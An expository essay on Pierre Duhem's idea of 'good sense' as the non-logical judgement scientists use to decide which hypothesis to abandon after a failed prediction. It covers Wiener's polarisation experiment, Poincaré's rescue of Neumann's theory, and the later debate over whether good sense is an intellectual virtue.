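# Duhem's "good sense": how scientists judge which hypothesis to abandon

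## Why a failed prediction does not say which assumption is wrong

The French physicist Pierre Duhem (1861–1916) used the term "good sense" (*bon sens*) for the reasons outside logic that lead a scientist to keep one hypothesis and give up another after a prediction fails. He needed the notion because a prediction in physics follows from a group of hypotheses together, so its failure shows that at least one of them is false but not which one. Philosophers now call this Duhem's problem.

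Duhem was a theoretical physicist before he was a philosopher, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he hoped to derive all of physics and chemistry from thermodynamics. His main philosophical book, *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), examines how physicists build and test theories. Duhem held that a physical theory represents and classifies experimental laws but does not explain them by uncovering the hidden nature of matter, and that it can be tested only by comparing its consequences with those laws.

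### The logic of a failed prediction

Write H for the hypothesis under test and O for the observation that a physicist expects on the strength of it. If H implied O by itself, the absence of O would refute H, by the rule that logicians call *modus tollens*: if H then O; not O; therefore not H. The philosopher Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, thinks that some laws of physics do face experience in this way. Kepler's first law puts each planet on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and a long run of positions that fit no such ellipse would refute it. Newton's theory is another matter. His three laws of motion and his law of gravity imply nothing observable about the solar system until an astronomer adds auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions, other than the one under test, that the derivation needs. Two of them are that no force except gravity acts on the planets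 and that the sun is far more massive than they are. With auxiliaries A₁ to Aₙ the inference runs:

If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O.
Not O.
Therefore, not (H and A₁ and … and Aₙ).

A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis H and its n auxiliary assumptions are not all true. Each of these n + 1 propositions can be true or false, which makes 2ⁿ⁺¹ combinations, and the failure rules out only the one in which all are true. With one auxiliary, A, three combinations remain: H false and A true, H true and A false, or both false. In general, H is true in 2ⁿ − 1 of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 remaining combinations. That share is one third with one auxiliary and rises towards one half as auxiliaries are added.

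These numbers count the possibilities that remain consistent with the result, but a physicist need not find them all equally believable. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the chapter of the book that contains the argument, Duhem remarks that a physicist who blames H can be only as sure of that verdict as he is of everything else he used. Suppose a physicist gives H a 50 per cent chance and each of four independent auxiliaries a 99 per cent chance, then learns that the five are not all true. The probability of H drops to about 4 per cent. If he had given each auxiliary only an 80 per cent chance, the probability of H would drop only to 37 per cent. The logic is the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from how confident he was in the auxiliaries before the experiment.

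Duhem confined the argument to physics. He contrasted it with physiology as Claude Bernard had described it, in which an experimenter can cut a nerve root, put his theory of nerves out of his mind and record whether the limb moves. A physicist cannot set theory aside in this way, because he needs it to set up his instruments and interpret their readings. A chemist who uses a thermometer also relies on physical theory, but a physicist testing physics has to rely on theories from his own science. Gillies accepts that the thesis has limits but doubts that they coincide with the borders of physics, since chemistry and physiology surely contain hypotheses that nobody can test alone. His Kepler example is open to question, however, because it treats the planet's positions as agreed. Duhem points out that an astronomer's measured positions already depend on optics, the theory of heat and the statics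 of gases, which he needs to correct for his telescope and for refraction in the air.

### Wiener's experiment on polarised light

Duhem's main illustration is an experiment that the German physicist Otto Wiener published in 1890. Physicists at the time took light to be a vibration in an elastic medium, the ether, at right angles to the ray. In polarised light the vibration keeps one orientation. They identified the "plane of polarisation" by a practical test, such as finding the plane in which light reflects from glass when the reflection polarises it, but this did not settle which way the ether moved. The historian Darrigol (2012), in *Poincaré's Light*, sorts the century's ether theories into two classes. Augustin Fresnel and most others held that the ether vibrated perpendicular to the plane of polarisation, while Franz Neumann, James MacCullagh and a few more held that it vibrated within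 the plane. Before Wiener's experiment, George Stokes had found that the polarisation of diffracted light confirmed Fresnel's choice, but similar experiments by Carl Holtzmann in 1856 confirmed Neumann's.

Wiener sent a beam onto a mirror at 45°, so that the reflected beam left at a right angle to the incoming one, and looked for light and dark interference bands where the two overlapped. He chose light polarised perpendicular to the plane of incidence, the plane that contains both beams. If Neumann was right, the ether in both beams vibrated along the same line, perpendicular to that plane, and the vibrations should have reinforced each other in some layers and cancelled in others. If Fresnel was right, the ether vibrated within the plane of incidence, and the vibrations of the two beams were at right angles and could not cancel anywhere. The biographical entry *Wiener, Otto* gives about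 2 × 10⁻⁵ centimetres as the spacing of the layers that he made visible in front of a mirror. No bands appeared in the test of Neumann's hypothesis, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong.

Duhem then lists what else Wiener had assumed. Besides Neumann's hypothesis (H) there were four propositions of accepted optics:

- light consists of simple periodic vibrations (A₁);
- these vibrations are at right angles to the ray (A₂);
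- the mean kinetic energy of the vibration at a point measures the intensity of the light there (A₃);
- the degree to which light attacks the coating of a photographic plate indicates that intensity (A₄).

Five propositions can be true or false in 32 combinations. The missing bands rule out only the one in which all five are true. Neumann's hypothesis is true in 15 of the 31 that remain. Duhem adds that Wiener relied on many other propositions, too many to list, so the actual number of remaining combinations is much larger.

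The mathematician Henri Poincaré defended one of the fifteen. By Duhem's account, he showed that a physicist can keep Neumann's hypothesis by giving up A₃ and measuring intensity by the mean potential energy of the medium, the energy stored in its deformation. Keeping a hypothesis after a failed prediction by changing an auxiliary assumption is called a rescue.

The mathematics of the ether theories shows why Neumann's theory can predict the same patterns as Fresnel's. In a theory of Neumann's type, let u be the displacement of the ether, ρ its density and K its elastic constant. The kinetic energy per unit volume is ½ρ(∂u/∂t)², and the potential energy is ½K(curl u)², where curl u measures how far the medium twists around each point. Define a second vector v whose rate of change equals K curl u. As Darrigol explains, Poincaré saw that v obeys the equation of motion of a theory of Fresnel's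 type, with a medium that has density 1/K and vibrates at right angles to u. The kinetic energy of this medium is ½(1/K)(∂v/∂t)². Substituting for ∂v/∂t gives ½K(curl u)², the potential energy of the first medium. So in every experiment like Wiener's, a physicist who believes in Neumann's ether and measures intensity by potential energy will expect the same pattern as a follower of Fresnel who measures it by kinetic energy. In Wiener's own arrangement, both expect no bands.

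Poincaré also attacked a different auxiliary assumption in his 1891 note *Sur la réflexion métallique*, a reply to two French colleagues, Alfred Cornu and Alfred Potier, who had sided with Wiener. The question was whether the surface of a mirror, lit head-on, must be a node, a place where the vibration vanishes. For glass, Fresnel's theory puts a node at the surface and Neumann's puts a maximum there. Potier thought that the two theories agreed on a node for silver, which reflects nearly all the light, because he treated the reflection as perfect from the start. Poincaré objected that the limit of a continuous function can be discontinuous, so a result for a perfect mirror might not hold for a nearly perfect one. When he did the full calculation, the ratio of reflected to incoming vibration tended to −1 in Fresnel's theory, which gives a node, and to +1 in Neumann's, which gives a maximum.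 Assumptions about reflection are not among the four that Duhem names, but they belong to his "many others" and could also be the false ones.

Poincaré denied that Wiener's result decided between Fresnel and Neumann, but he did not side with Neumann. He called his scepticism relative and observed that the remaining reasons all favoured Fresnel, whose theory needed a simpler assumption about how metals absorb light. He thought the strongest reason came from the aberration of starlight and from Hippolyte Fizeau's experiment on the speed of light in moving water.

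James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory later changed the question. In it, a light wave has an electric field that vibrates in Fresnel's direction and a magnetic field that vibrates in Neumann's, so there is no single direction of vibration. Wiener's missing bands then became evidence that a photographic plate responds to the electric field.

### The doctor, the watchmaker and the crucial experiment

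Duhem compares a physicist whose theory has made a false prediction to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel until he finds the broken one, but a doctor cannot dissect the patient and has to infer where the illness lies from disorders that affect the whole body. The comparison rests on the claim that the hypotheses of a physical theory yield predictions only in combination, so nobody can test one alone. It also leaves room for skill, since doctors do make diagnoses, some better than others, although the symptoms do not strictly entail them.

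Poincaré and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy, contemporaries of Duhem, held that a failed prediction cannot refute certain principles because they serve as definitions. Le Roy's example was the law that a freely falling body accelerates uniformly. If a body accelerates unevenly, physicists say it was not falling freely and look for the obstacle. Duhem agreed that they would do this and thought they were right to, since giving up the law would destroy a large and successful theory over a small discrepancy. But he thought physicists might still abandon such a principle later. For thousands of years, the principle that light travels in straight lines had practically defined a straight line, and physicists attributed the diffraction effects that Francesco Grimaldi observed to some cause of error. Eventually they gave up the principle and rebuilt optics.

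The same reasoning led Duhem to deny that physics can have crucial experiments. By a crucial experiment he meant something like Francis Bacon's idea of listing every hypothesis that could account for the phenomena and eliminating all but one by experiment, which would make the remaining one certain. The textbook case was Léon Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which many took as proof that light is a wave and not a stream of particles. Duhem had two objections. First, the result counts against a whole system of particle optics, including its assumptions about how matter attracts the particles, so changing another part of the system might have saved the particle hypothesis. Second, even if every other assumption were certain, refuting one hypothesis would establish its rival only if no third were possible. Geometers can rule out a third possibility when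 they prove a theorem by reducing its contradictory to absurdity, but physicists can never be sure that they have thought of every hypothesis. Maxwell had in fact produced a third account of light.

Gillies proposes a weaker definition of a crucial experiment, as one that eliminates one of two competing theories without proving the other. This answers the worry about unimagined alternatives but not the worry about auxiliary assumptions, because a physicist still needs them to derive the conflicting predictions.

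### Two problems under one name

Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence does not settle what to believe. It takes two forms. In holist underdetermination, a prediction has failed and the scientist must decide which of the assumptions behind it to change. In contrastive underdetermination, two theories fit all the data and the scientist must decide which to prefer. Duhem was mainly concerned with the holist form, as *Duhemian good sense and agent reliabilism* notes, and he introduced good sense to deal with it. He also knew of the contrastive form, writing in 1893 that logic alone cannot stop a physicist from representing one group of laws by several irreconcilable theories (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

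Wiener's case shows how easily the problem of what to blame for a failed prediction can turn into the problem of choosing between two theories that both fit the result. Once Poincaré had changed the measure of intensity, Neumann's theory agreed with the result as well as Fresnel's did. The distinction between the problems affects what a scientist can hope to learn from further experiments. These may expose a bad repair, since altered assumptions usually have consequences elsewhere. But if two theories share all their observable consequences, no experiment will separate them, and anyone who prefers one must do so on other grounds, such as simplicity or unity with the rest of physics.

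The label "Duhem–Quine thesis" is also confusing because it joins two different claims. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's claim from groups of hypotheses in physics to all human knowledge, including mathematics and logic. He added that anyone can hold any statement true "come what may" by making large enough changes elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Duhem would have rejected this addition. Duhem claimed that a failed prediction is ambiguous, which can be true even if no workable repair would save a given hypothesis. Each of the 31 combinations in Wiener's case avoids contradiction, but someone would still have to replace its false hypotheses with ones that yield the result Wiener saw, as Poincaré did for one combination.

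### Natural classification

If logic leaves the choice open, something else has to make one choice better than another. For Duhem, that is the goal physics moves towards, a "natural classification" that orders experimental laws in a way that reflects real relations between things. Theories approach this goal as they mature but never reach it. The idea is in tension with his view that theories do not explain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some commentators count him as a kind of realist because of it. He compared physics to a ball in flight. Nobody can guess where it will land from a single glance, but someone who has followed it from the start can extend its path. A physicist therefore has to know a theory's history to judge where it is heading.

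The best sign that a theory is a natural classification is that it successfully predicts something not yet observed when the theory was framed. According to *Duhemian good sense and agent reliabilism*, Duhem regarded success in such predictions as the "highest test" of a theory. His example was Neptune. Duhem writes that to show that Newton's principle belongs to a natural classification of celestial motions, a theorist must be able to deduce from the path of Uranus that an unknown planet exists, and then find it through his telescope.

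Gillies compares two cases in which predictions from Newton's theory failed. In the 1840s the observed orbit of Uranus disagreed with the one calculated from the theory and its auxiliary assumptions. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier blamed the assumption about the number of planets and calculated where another planet would have to be. In September 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of that place. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the calculations. Its closest point to the sun was advancing too fast, by about 41 seconds of arc (less than an eightieth of a degree) per century in Simon Newcomb's estimate of 1898. Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, this time close to the sun, but nobody found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity with his general theory of relativity, which gave an extra advance of 42.89 seconds per century, within Newcomb's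 margin of error.

The anomalies in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury had looked alike, and Leverrier had treated them in the same way. Yet Uranus required a change to an auxiliary assumption, while Mercury required a change to the main theory. Nobody could have known this from the failed predictions alone, and the novel prediction that proved Leverrier right about Uranus came only after he had decided which assumption to blame. Duhem offered only good sense as a guide for scientists who must choose before such a result arrives.

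## What Duhem wrote about good sense

Duhem's main statement about good sense fills little more than three pages of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), at the end of the chapter on theory and experiment, under the heading "Good sense is the judge of hypotheses which ought to be abandoned". He gave good sense a much larger role in his 1915 lectures on German science to Catholic students in Bordeaux. Philip Wiener's English translation of the 1906 book differs from the French in several places that affect the argument.

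Good sense is needed only where logic leaves a choice. In *La Théorie physique*, the French original, Duhem sets out a few pages later the three conditions that logic places on hypotheses: none may contradict itself, none may contradict another, and all of them together must have consequences that represent the whole body of experimental laws closely enough. Within these limits theorists may choose whatever foundations they like, and Duhem wonders whether such freedom is the most awkward constraint of all. He also admits that the demand for consistency across physics rests on an intuition that physicists can neither justify nor ignore.

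### The cautious physicist and the bold one

Duhem imagines two physicists facing the same failed prediction. One protects the fundamental hypotheses and restores agreement by complicating the way he applies them, pointing to causes of error and adding corrections. The other has no patience with such devices and changes one of the assumptions that support the whole system. Neither may accuse the other of being illogical. The translation says their methods are "justifiable only by experiment", but the French word is *justiciables*, which describes a person who must answer to a particular court. Duhem means that both methods must be judged by experiment, and if both satisfy it, each physicist may logically be content with his work.

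We may still prefer the work of one of them. Duhem writes that some opinions involve no contradiction and are nevertheless "perfectly unreasonable". He calls the motives that rule them out "reasons which reason does not know", a phrase he borrows from the seventeenth-century mathematician and religious writer Blaise Pascal.

These motives can favour either physicist. The bold one may have been hasty if he overturned a vast and harmonious theory that a slight correction would have saved. The cautious one may be childish if he props up the worm-eaten columns of a tottering building when he could clear them away and build something simple and solid. The comparison depends on how much the theory covers, how well its parts fit together, how small a correction would do, how many repairs it has already needed, and how simple the replacement would be. Duhem does not say how to weigh these against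 each other or how many repairs are too many, so two physicists could agree on all of them and still reach different verdicts.

Duhem also does not claim that good sense can always decide. He wrote *il se peut que le bon sens nous permette de décider*, meaning that good sense may allow us to decide, which leaves room for cases in which it does not. The translation, "it may be good sense that permits us to decide", wrongly implies that something certainly allows us to decide and that it is probably good sense.

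Duhem says scientists quarrel because the reasons of good sense do not compel agreement as logic does. They are *vague et flottant*, vague and wavering, and do not become clear to everyone at the same time. Followers of an old system and a new one can therefore argue for years, with each side claiming good sense for itself. His example is the French physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot, who kept adding hypotheses to save the particle theory of light while Fresnel kept producing experiments in favour of waves.

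Duhem claims that such indecision always ends, because good sense eventually favours one side so clearly that the other gives up, even though it could continue without logical error. His only example is Biot's retreat after Foucault's experiment, and one case cannot support a claim about all disputes. The claim is also hard to test because Duhem sets no time limit, so a defender can say of any ongoing dispute that good sense has not settled it yet.

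Logic does not determine when to give up a hypothesis, so Duhem advises physicists to speed up progress by making their good sense "more lucid and more vigilant". This mostly means removing the passions and interests that cloud it. He says that nothing delays a needed reform more than the vanity that makes a physicist too indulgent towards his own system and too severe towards another's. He concludes, crediting Claude Bernard, that sound criticism of a hypothesis depends on certain moral conditions. Besides being a good mathematician and a skilful experimenter, one must be a *juge impartial et loyal*. The translation renders *loyal* as "faithful", but for a judge the word means honest or fair.

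In passages that Duhem quotes at the start of the chapter, Bernard warned that people who believe too strongly in their own theories make poor observations because they look only for confirmation, and that people who experiment to destroy a rival's theory make the same mistake in reverse. His remedy went beyond fairness, since he wanted experimenters to disregard their own opinions, and everyone else's, when the result comes in. A physicist cannot set his theories aside, so Duhem can take from Bernard only the demand for even-handedness. Duhem's impartial physicist still holds a theory, but he judges it as strictly as he judges its rivals.

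Duhem uses "good sense" in two ways in these pages. He defines it as the reasons themselves, but when he advises physicists to sharpen it, he treats it as an ability they can improve. Someone can accept that such reasons exist but doubt that there is any special ability for seeing them.

### Accepted principles and the work of genius

Two sections earlier, Duhem seems to side with the cautious physicist. He says that in every period physicists agree to accept certain elements of theory without testing them, and that a physicist who has to repair a theory will surely change something else. He is discussing Le Roy's law of free fall, and he gives two reasons for keeping it. Giving up the law would do damage, and the search for obstacles to free fall has succeeded so often that physicists can count on its succeeding again. These reasons are neither vague nor wavering, so at least some of the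 reasons of good sense can be put into words.

He then adds that a physicist may one day refuse to look for causes of error, reform one of the propositions that everyone held untouchable, and so accomplish the work of genius that gives the theory a new career. This is a sharp turn in the translation, where the previous sentence says that acting in this way "would be awkward and ill inspired". In the milder French, the physicist *pourrait être maladroit et mal inspiré* (might be clumsy and ill inspired), so Duhem is saying that the reformer may turn out to be either clumsy or a genius.

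The French wording also connects the passages. In both, Duhem says that experiment leaves the search for the error to the physicist's *sagacité*, a word the translation omits from the section on good sense. He also says in both that logic forbids neither caution nor boldness.

The passages are harder to reconcile on who has good sense while the matter is still open. A physicist who attacks a principle that all his colleagues accept is doing what nearly all of them think foolish. If good sense were the opinion that competent people share at the time, the genius would lack it. The passages agree only if good sense is a kind of discernment that some people, including the genius, have before others. Duhem describes it this way when he says that its reasons do not appear to all minds at once. But a crank also rejects what his colleagues accept, and Duhem distinguishes him from the genius only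 by what happens afterwards. He notes that wonderful progress followed when physicists gave up the principle that light travels in straight lines.

Duhem does give some idea of how a bold step becomes sensible. In the case of diffraction, he writes, physicists "tired" of blaming errors, which suggests that the excuses became more burdensome as they accumulated, like the repairs to the tottering building. In the next chapter he argues that hypotheses evolve gradually and are never created suddenly, so even the work of genius has a long preparation. The cautious rule is still right in most cases. It fails in the rare cases where the accepted principle is the false hypothesis in the group, and scientists cannot use the rule or its past success to identify those cases in advance.

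### Pascal's two minds and Duhem's types of scientist

Duhem took more than a phrase from Pascal. According to Stoffel (1993), in *Blaise Pascal dans l’œuvre de Pierre Duhem*, Duhem's contemporaries reported that he knew the *Pensées*, Pascal's unfinished notes in defence of Christianity, almost by heart. Pascal distinguished the geometrical mind (*esprit géométrique*) from the intuitive mind (*esprit de finesse*). The geometrical mind starts from a few explicit principles and deduces what follows. The intuitive mind deals with principles that are in everyday use and in plain view, but so fine and numerous that a person almost always misses some. It has to take them in together, which requires good eyesight more than long reasoning.

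In *Essays in the History and Philosophy of Science*, an English collection that includes a 1915 essay on German science, Duhem (1996) compares the geometrical mind to an army on parade, where every soldier has a fixed place. He compares the intuitive mind to riflemen attacking a hillside, who share an aim but each choose when to leap forward and when to creep. This helps to explain why the reasons of good sense cannot compel agreement. Even good reasons may be too numerous and too subtle for anyone to set out as a proof.

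In the 1906 book Duhem had added his own classification of minds. In his scheme, strong but narrow minds grasp abstract ideas and follow long deductions, while ample but weak minds can picture many concrete things at once but have trouble with abstraction. He gave Napoleon as an example of an ample mind, identified this type with Pascal's intuitive mind, and thought it typical of the English, whose physicists liked to build mechanical models. He did not consider an ample mind an advantage in theoretical physics, and expected only abstract minds to accept his account of theory at once.

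Yet for Duhem, the reasons of good sense appeal to the intuitive mind. The translation has "the *ample* 'mind of finesse'", which makes the difficulty clearer, but "ample" is not in the French of that sentence. A physicist could therefore have the kind of mind that builds good theories but be poorly equipped to see when to give one up. Duhem's answer in 1915 was that the greatest scientists, such as Newton, Gauss and Helmholtz, have all their faculties in proportion, while most people have one that is strong at the expense of another.

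By then he attributed the intuitive mind to the French, whom he had earlier described as abstract and deductive, and the geometrical mind to the Germans. He conceded that such judgements are often true of a people but never of all its members. His generalizations are weak evidence about how scientists think, since he chose his examples to fit and measured nothing. Roger Ariew and Peter Barker, who edited the English collection, call the lectures wartime propaganda, though they add that Duhem praised German scientists in them. Duhem's claim that a person can have much skill in deduction and little good sense, or the reverse, does not depend on the national comparisons.

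### Axioms, experiments and historical texts

In 1906 Duhem gave good sense one task, judging which hypothesis to abandon. In the lectures of *La science allemande*, Duhem (1915) puts it at the start of every science. He begins with arithmetic and geometry, where a few axioms support countless theorems. A child who is told that a whole is greater than its part, or that exactly one straight line joins two points, sees at once that it is true. But someone who knows no geometry cannot know whether to believe that a sphere's volume is its surface multiplied by a third of its radius until he has followed a proof. Duhem uses "common sense" and "good sense" interchangeably for the ability to see that axioms are true, and says that it is what Pascal called the heart. For Pascal, the heart feels that space has three dimensions and that the numbers are infinite, and reason then proves that no square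 number is double another.

Deduction needs a different talent. Duhem likens it to a mule on a steep path, which moves one foot only when the other three are secure. Inventive mathematicians find this pace unbearable and skip steps. When the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace reached a conclusion he knew to be wrong, he checked the steps he had described as easy to see, and always found the mistake there. Duhem thinks that people with lively good sense often struggle with deduction, and that people who excel at it often lack good sense.

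Duhem adds in the essay that "intuition discovers truths" and demonstration comes afterwards to certify them, since a mathematician must suspect a truth before he can look for its proof. He did not think the intuitive mind infallible, however, and gives an example of its going wrong. Mathematicians had believed that every continuous function has a derivative, which roughly means that an unbroken curve must have a definite slope at most of its points, until Karl Weierstrass constructed continuous functions that have no derivative anywhere.

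He trusted it, however, to settle whether Euclid's postulate about parallel lines is true of space, which deduction cannot establish. Gauss, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevskii had developed geometries that deny the postulate, and Poincaré had shown that these contain no contradiction unless Euclid's own geometry does. Duhem argues from ordinary experience that the postulate is true. Everyone knows, he says, that a sculptor can make a small figure with exactly the shape of a large model, and the Stone Age deer hunters of the Vézère valley never doubted it. Figures can have the same shape at different sizes only if Euclid's postulate holds. The deduction is correct, but experience shows only that a carving closely resembles its model, not that the match is exact. In a uniformly curved space, the angles of a triangle differ from 180 degrees by an amount proportional to its area, so in an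 object the size of a carving the difference could be far too small to notice. Duhem had written in 1906 that the observations of common sense lack precision.

In physics, the intuitive mind picks hypotheses out of a tangle of measurements, instruments and changing theories, and connects a theory's abstract quantities with the objects in a laboratory. That connection, Duhem says, "is felt, not concluded". He criticised the German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff for introducing each principle with "we can and will posit", as if it had no history. But he also saw a use in Kirchhoff's bluntness, because French physicists tended to lead a student so gently towards a hypothesis that they mistook the preparation for a proof. Duhem's warning that making a principle attractive does not demonstrate it also applies to good sense, which can deceive the person who relies on it.

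Duhem's example for the experimental sciences was Louis Pasteur. According to Estrada Olguin's (2017) summary of the lecture in *Bon sens and noûs*, Pasteur started with a preconceived idea, tested it, altered it to fit the facts, and repeated the process. The first idea was bound to be risky and was often false, but successive corrections could turn it into a fruitful hypothesis. The ideas in such work are richer and less precise than those of geometry, so the rules of logic are not enough for reasoning about them. The experimenter also needs what Estrada Olguin translates as a "sense of fairness", which Duhem calls one of the forms of good sense. On this account, scientists use good sense at every step of an inquiry, long before they have to decide whether to abandon a theory.

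Duhem thought that historians also depend on good sense. A historian who examines a document has to notice many small things at once, as Pascal's intuitive mind does, and he cannot do this by following a fixed procedure. Duhem objected to German scholars who, as he saw it, claimed that their method led infallibly from texts to conclusions. He allowed that they had restrained the French, whose vivid imagination sometimes led them to go beyond what the documents supported.

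Duhem made his widest claim about good sense in a letter to his friend Joseph Récamier, which Estrada Olguin quotes. Answering the objection that religious belief rests on ideas nobody can define and principles nobody can prove, he replied that the same is true of physics, mechanics and even geometry. He held that their first notions and principles, and all their solidity, come from good sense, which is not scientific at all. The reply weakens one objection to faith but offers no evidence for faith, since astrologers could also say that their principles are undefined and unproved. The historian R. N. D. Martin, whom Estrada Olguin cites, finds that Duhem relied increasingly on Pascal's approach over his career, and warns that he seldom announced such changes of view.

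### The properties that Duhem gives to good sense

Put together, the texts give good sense these properties:

- It supplies reasons or principles that logic cannot supply, and it never licenses a contradiction.
- It grasps many considerations together instead of proceeding step by step, so its grounds are hard to state in full.
- Everyone has some of it, but people have unequal amounts.
- A person can sharpen it, and vanity, passion and interest dull it.
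- It can be mistaken, and proof or experiment may correct it.
- When it judges theories, its reasons reach different people at different times, and in the end they prevail.

In the lectures, Duhem also attributes immediate certainty about axioms to good sense. This is hard to reconcile with its role in choosing between theories, since a child accepts an axiom at once, while Biot and Fresnel disagreed for years. Duhem's remark that good sense has several forms could resolve this. An axiom is simple enough to judge at a glance, but a choice between theories depends on many considerations, which different people notice in different orders. Even so, certainty about axioms is no reason to be equally confident in choices between theories.

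### What Duhem left open

Duhem does not make clear whether good sense belongs to a person or to a community. He tells physicists to sharpen it "within themselves", and his impartial judge is an individual. But he also writes that a quarrel ends when good sense comes out in favor of one side and the other side gives up. That could mean that each opponent finally sees the reasons for himself, or that the profession has reached a verdict that the last holdouts can no longer resist. Later readers have developed both interpretations.

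Duhem also does not say whether good sense justifies a belief or only a decision to stop. Most of the verbs he used in 1906 describe actions: a physicist abandons a hypothesis, gives up the struggle or stops defending a system. He calls the hypothesis that replaces the old one "more fruitful" but does not say that it is more likely to be true. Yet he also calls certain *opinions* unreasonable, and he wants a judge who can estimate how well a theory agrees with the facts. Belief and action can differ in practice. A physicist might think that a hypothesis has a 40 per cent chance of being true and still sensibly drop it because he has run out of ways to develop it. Another might work on a new idea he thinks is probably false because it suggests good experiments.

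Duhem was convinced that physics approaches a natural classification. This would connect good sense to truth, since a sensible choice would then be a step towards the real order of things. But Estrada Olguin points out that Duhem rests this conviction on the same "reasons of the heart" as good sense. It therefore cannot independently confirm that the choices of good sense lead to the truth.

Finally, Duhem gives no workable way to tell who has good sense while a dispute is going on. People can identify the sensible party by its success only afterwards. Vanity and self-interest are easier to look for in advance, but Duhem gives no evidence that physicists who are free of them choose better. In 1915, when France was at war with Germany, Duhem, who was French, called French science the "principal depository of good sense in the world", an example of the passions he had warned against. A physicist's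 confidence in his own good sense is no evidence that he has it, either. Descartes had joked that good sense must be the most evenly distributed thing in the world, because nobody wants more of it than he already has. Duhem quoted the line to deny that people have equal shares, but if everyone is satisfied with his share, people with little good sense will be satisfied too.

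## The dispute over whether good sense is an intellectual virtue

Since 2007 philosophers have argued about whether Duhem's good sense is an intellectual virtue, meaning a quality that makes a person good at inquiry. If it is, the qualities a scientist brought to a choice could justify her in keeping one hypothesis and dropping another, even if no rule dictated the choice and the decisive evidence had not yet arrived. This would fill a gap Duhem left, and might fill a second by giving us a way to recognise a sensible scientist other than by her later success.

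### Two kinds of virtue epistemology

Virtue epistemology began in the 1980s as a counterpart to virtue ethics. Virtue ethicists judge an act by the character behind it, such as kindness or spite, and virtue epistemologists similarly ask whether a belief came from care, haste or good eyesight. Other epistemologists usually start with justified belief and call a person intellectually virtuous if her habits tend to produce it, whereas virtue epistemologists start with the person and count a belief as justified when it comes from her virtues.

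Responsibilists are virtue epistemologists who take intellectual virtues to be traits of character, such as patience, humility and courage. Linda Zagzebski set out such a view in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996). She argued that no set of rules can settle what a person ought to do in every moral situation, and she wanted a theory of belief that did not depend on rules either. She counts sobriety, impartiality and courage among the intellectual virtues.

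Reliabilists count any quality that regularly leads a person to the truth, including a good memory, as an intellectual virtue. John Greco developed his version, agent reliabilism, in 1999 to repair a simpler theory, which held that a belief is justified whenever it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs. His counterexample to the simpler theory, taken from Alvin Plantinga, is a woman with a rare brain lesion that makes her believe she has a brain lesion. She has no symptoms, and nobody has told her about the lesion. She may even have strong evidence that her brain is healthy, but the lesion keeps her from considering it. The process cannot go wrong, since only people with the lesion undergo it, yet hardly anyone would call her belief justified.

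Greco therefore required that a belief come from "stable and reliable dispositions" that make up the believer's cognitive character, meaning her natural faculties and acquired habits of thought. The character requirement matters more than stability, because a lesion could last a lifetime. He added that she must show these dispositions when thinking conscientiously, in the ordinary state of trying to get things right rather than to comfort herself or attract attention. Both conditions matter for Duhem's physicist. If he senses which hypothesis is wrong but cannot fully state his grounds, he looks rather like the woman with the lesion, unless this sense belongs to a trained way of thinking.

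### Virtues in place of rules

David Stump proposed in 2007 that Duhem was in effect a virtue epistemologist. Where logic left the choice open, Duhem, like Zagzebski, turned to the qualities of the person choosing. The qualities they looked for also match. Duhem wanted an impartial judge, and in his 1915 lectures he said that the pursuit of truth requires rectitude, probity and detachment from interest and passion. Stump concluded that the "intellectual and moral virtues of the scientist determine scientific knowledge" (quoted in Kidd 2011, *Pierre Duhem’s epistemic aims and the intellectual virtue of humility*).

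The matching lists prove little, because almost everyone who advises scientists recommends honesty and impartiality, usually without thinking that these qualities turn a belief into knowledge. Stump's claim depends on the word "determine", which can mean either making something so or judging whether it is so. A court's guilty verdict does both, since it makes the defendant a convict and is also an opinion about whether he committed the crime. A judge's impartiality makes that opinion more trustworthy, but it cannot make the defendant guilty. Duhem treats the physicist's judgement as an opinion of this sort when he warns against vanity, since he is telling the physicist to remove passions that hide reasons already there. Fairweather, in *The epistemic value of good sense*, reads Stump as saying that a theory becomes the one worth choosing because scientists with good sense select it. If that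 reading is right, Stump needs "determine" to mean something closer to making a theory worth choosing than to judging whether it is.

Fairweather also doubts that impartiality could settle the choice between two theories that agree with all the evidence, since someone who goes only by the evidence has no reason to prefer either. Quine's remedy was to stay with the theory one already holds, because no rival has been shown to be better. This breaks the tie, but Fairweather thinks such partiality to one's own side sounds more like a vice than a virtue.

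The objection is strong when a scientist must choose between two theories that fit everything equally well. A physicist whose prediction has failed seldom faces such a choice. Some repairs would do more damage than others, and an impartial physicist can take that into account. Poincaré was impartial in this way when he denied that Wiener's experiment had refuted Neumann but still leaned towards Fresnel for other reasons. If this case is typical, the virtues help a scientist weigh reasons properly but do not replace them.

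### Whether good sense justifies or only explains

Ivanova (2010), in *Pierre Duhem’s Good Sense as a guide to Theory Choice*, agreed with Stump about the qualities that make up good sense but not about what they achieve. One of her objections was that virtue epistemologists try to explain how people acquire justified true beliefs, whereas Duhem denied that physicists would ever have a perfect theory reflecting the true order of nature. She partly answered this herself, arguing that a natural classification still reveals something true about the relations between phenomena, and that people can work towards a goal they will never reach.

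Her main objection concerned justification. She read Duhem as holding that only evidence, above all a successful novel prediction, justifies believing that a theory is approaching a natural classification. A physicist who chooses a theory before such evidence arrives gives it no more than "some provisional standing". She thinks ties between theories are temporary. Two theories may fit all the available evidence until new evidence, or a better understanding of the old, favours one of them. Nobody can say until then that the scientists who had picked it showed good sense. In words that Fairweather quotes, good sense is "posited post hoc to explain the history of science", and it cannot determine a choice.

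This reading fits Duhem's praise of novel prediction and the case of Neptune, but it fits the 1906 section on good sense less well. Duhem advised physicists to sharpen their good sense, which would be pointless if good sense were only a label for historians to attach later. He also called some opinions unreasonable even though they contradicted nothing.

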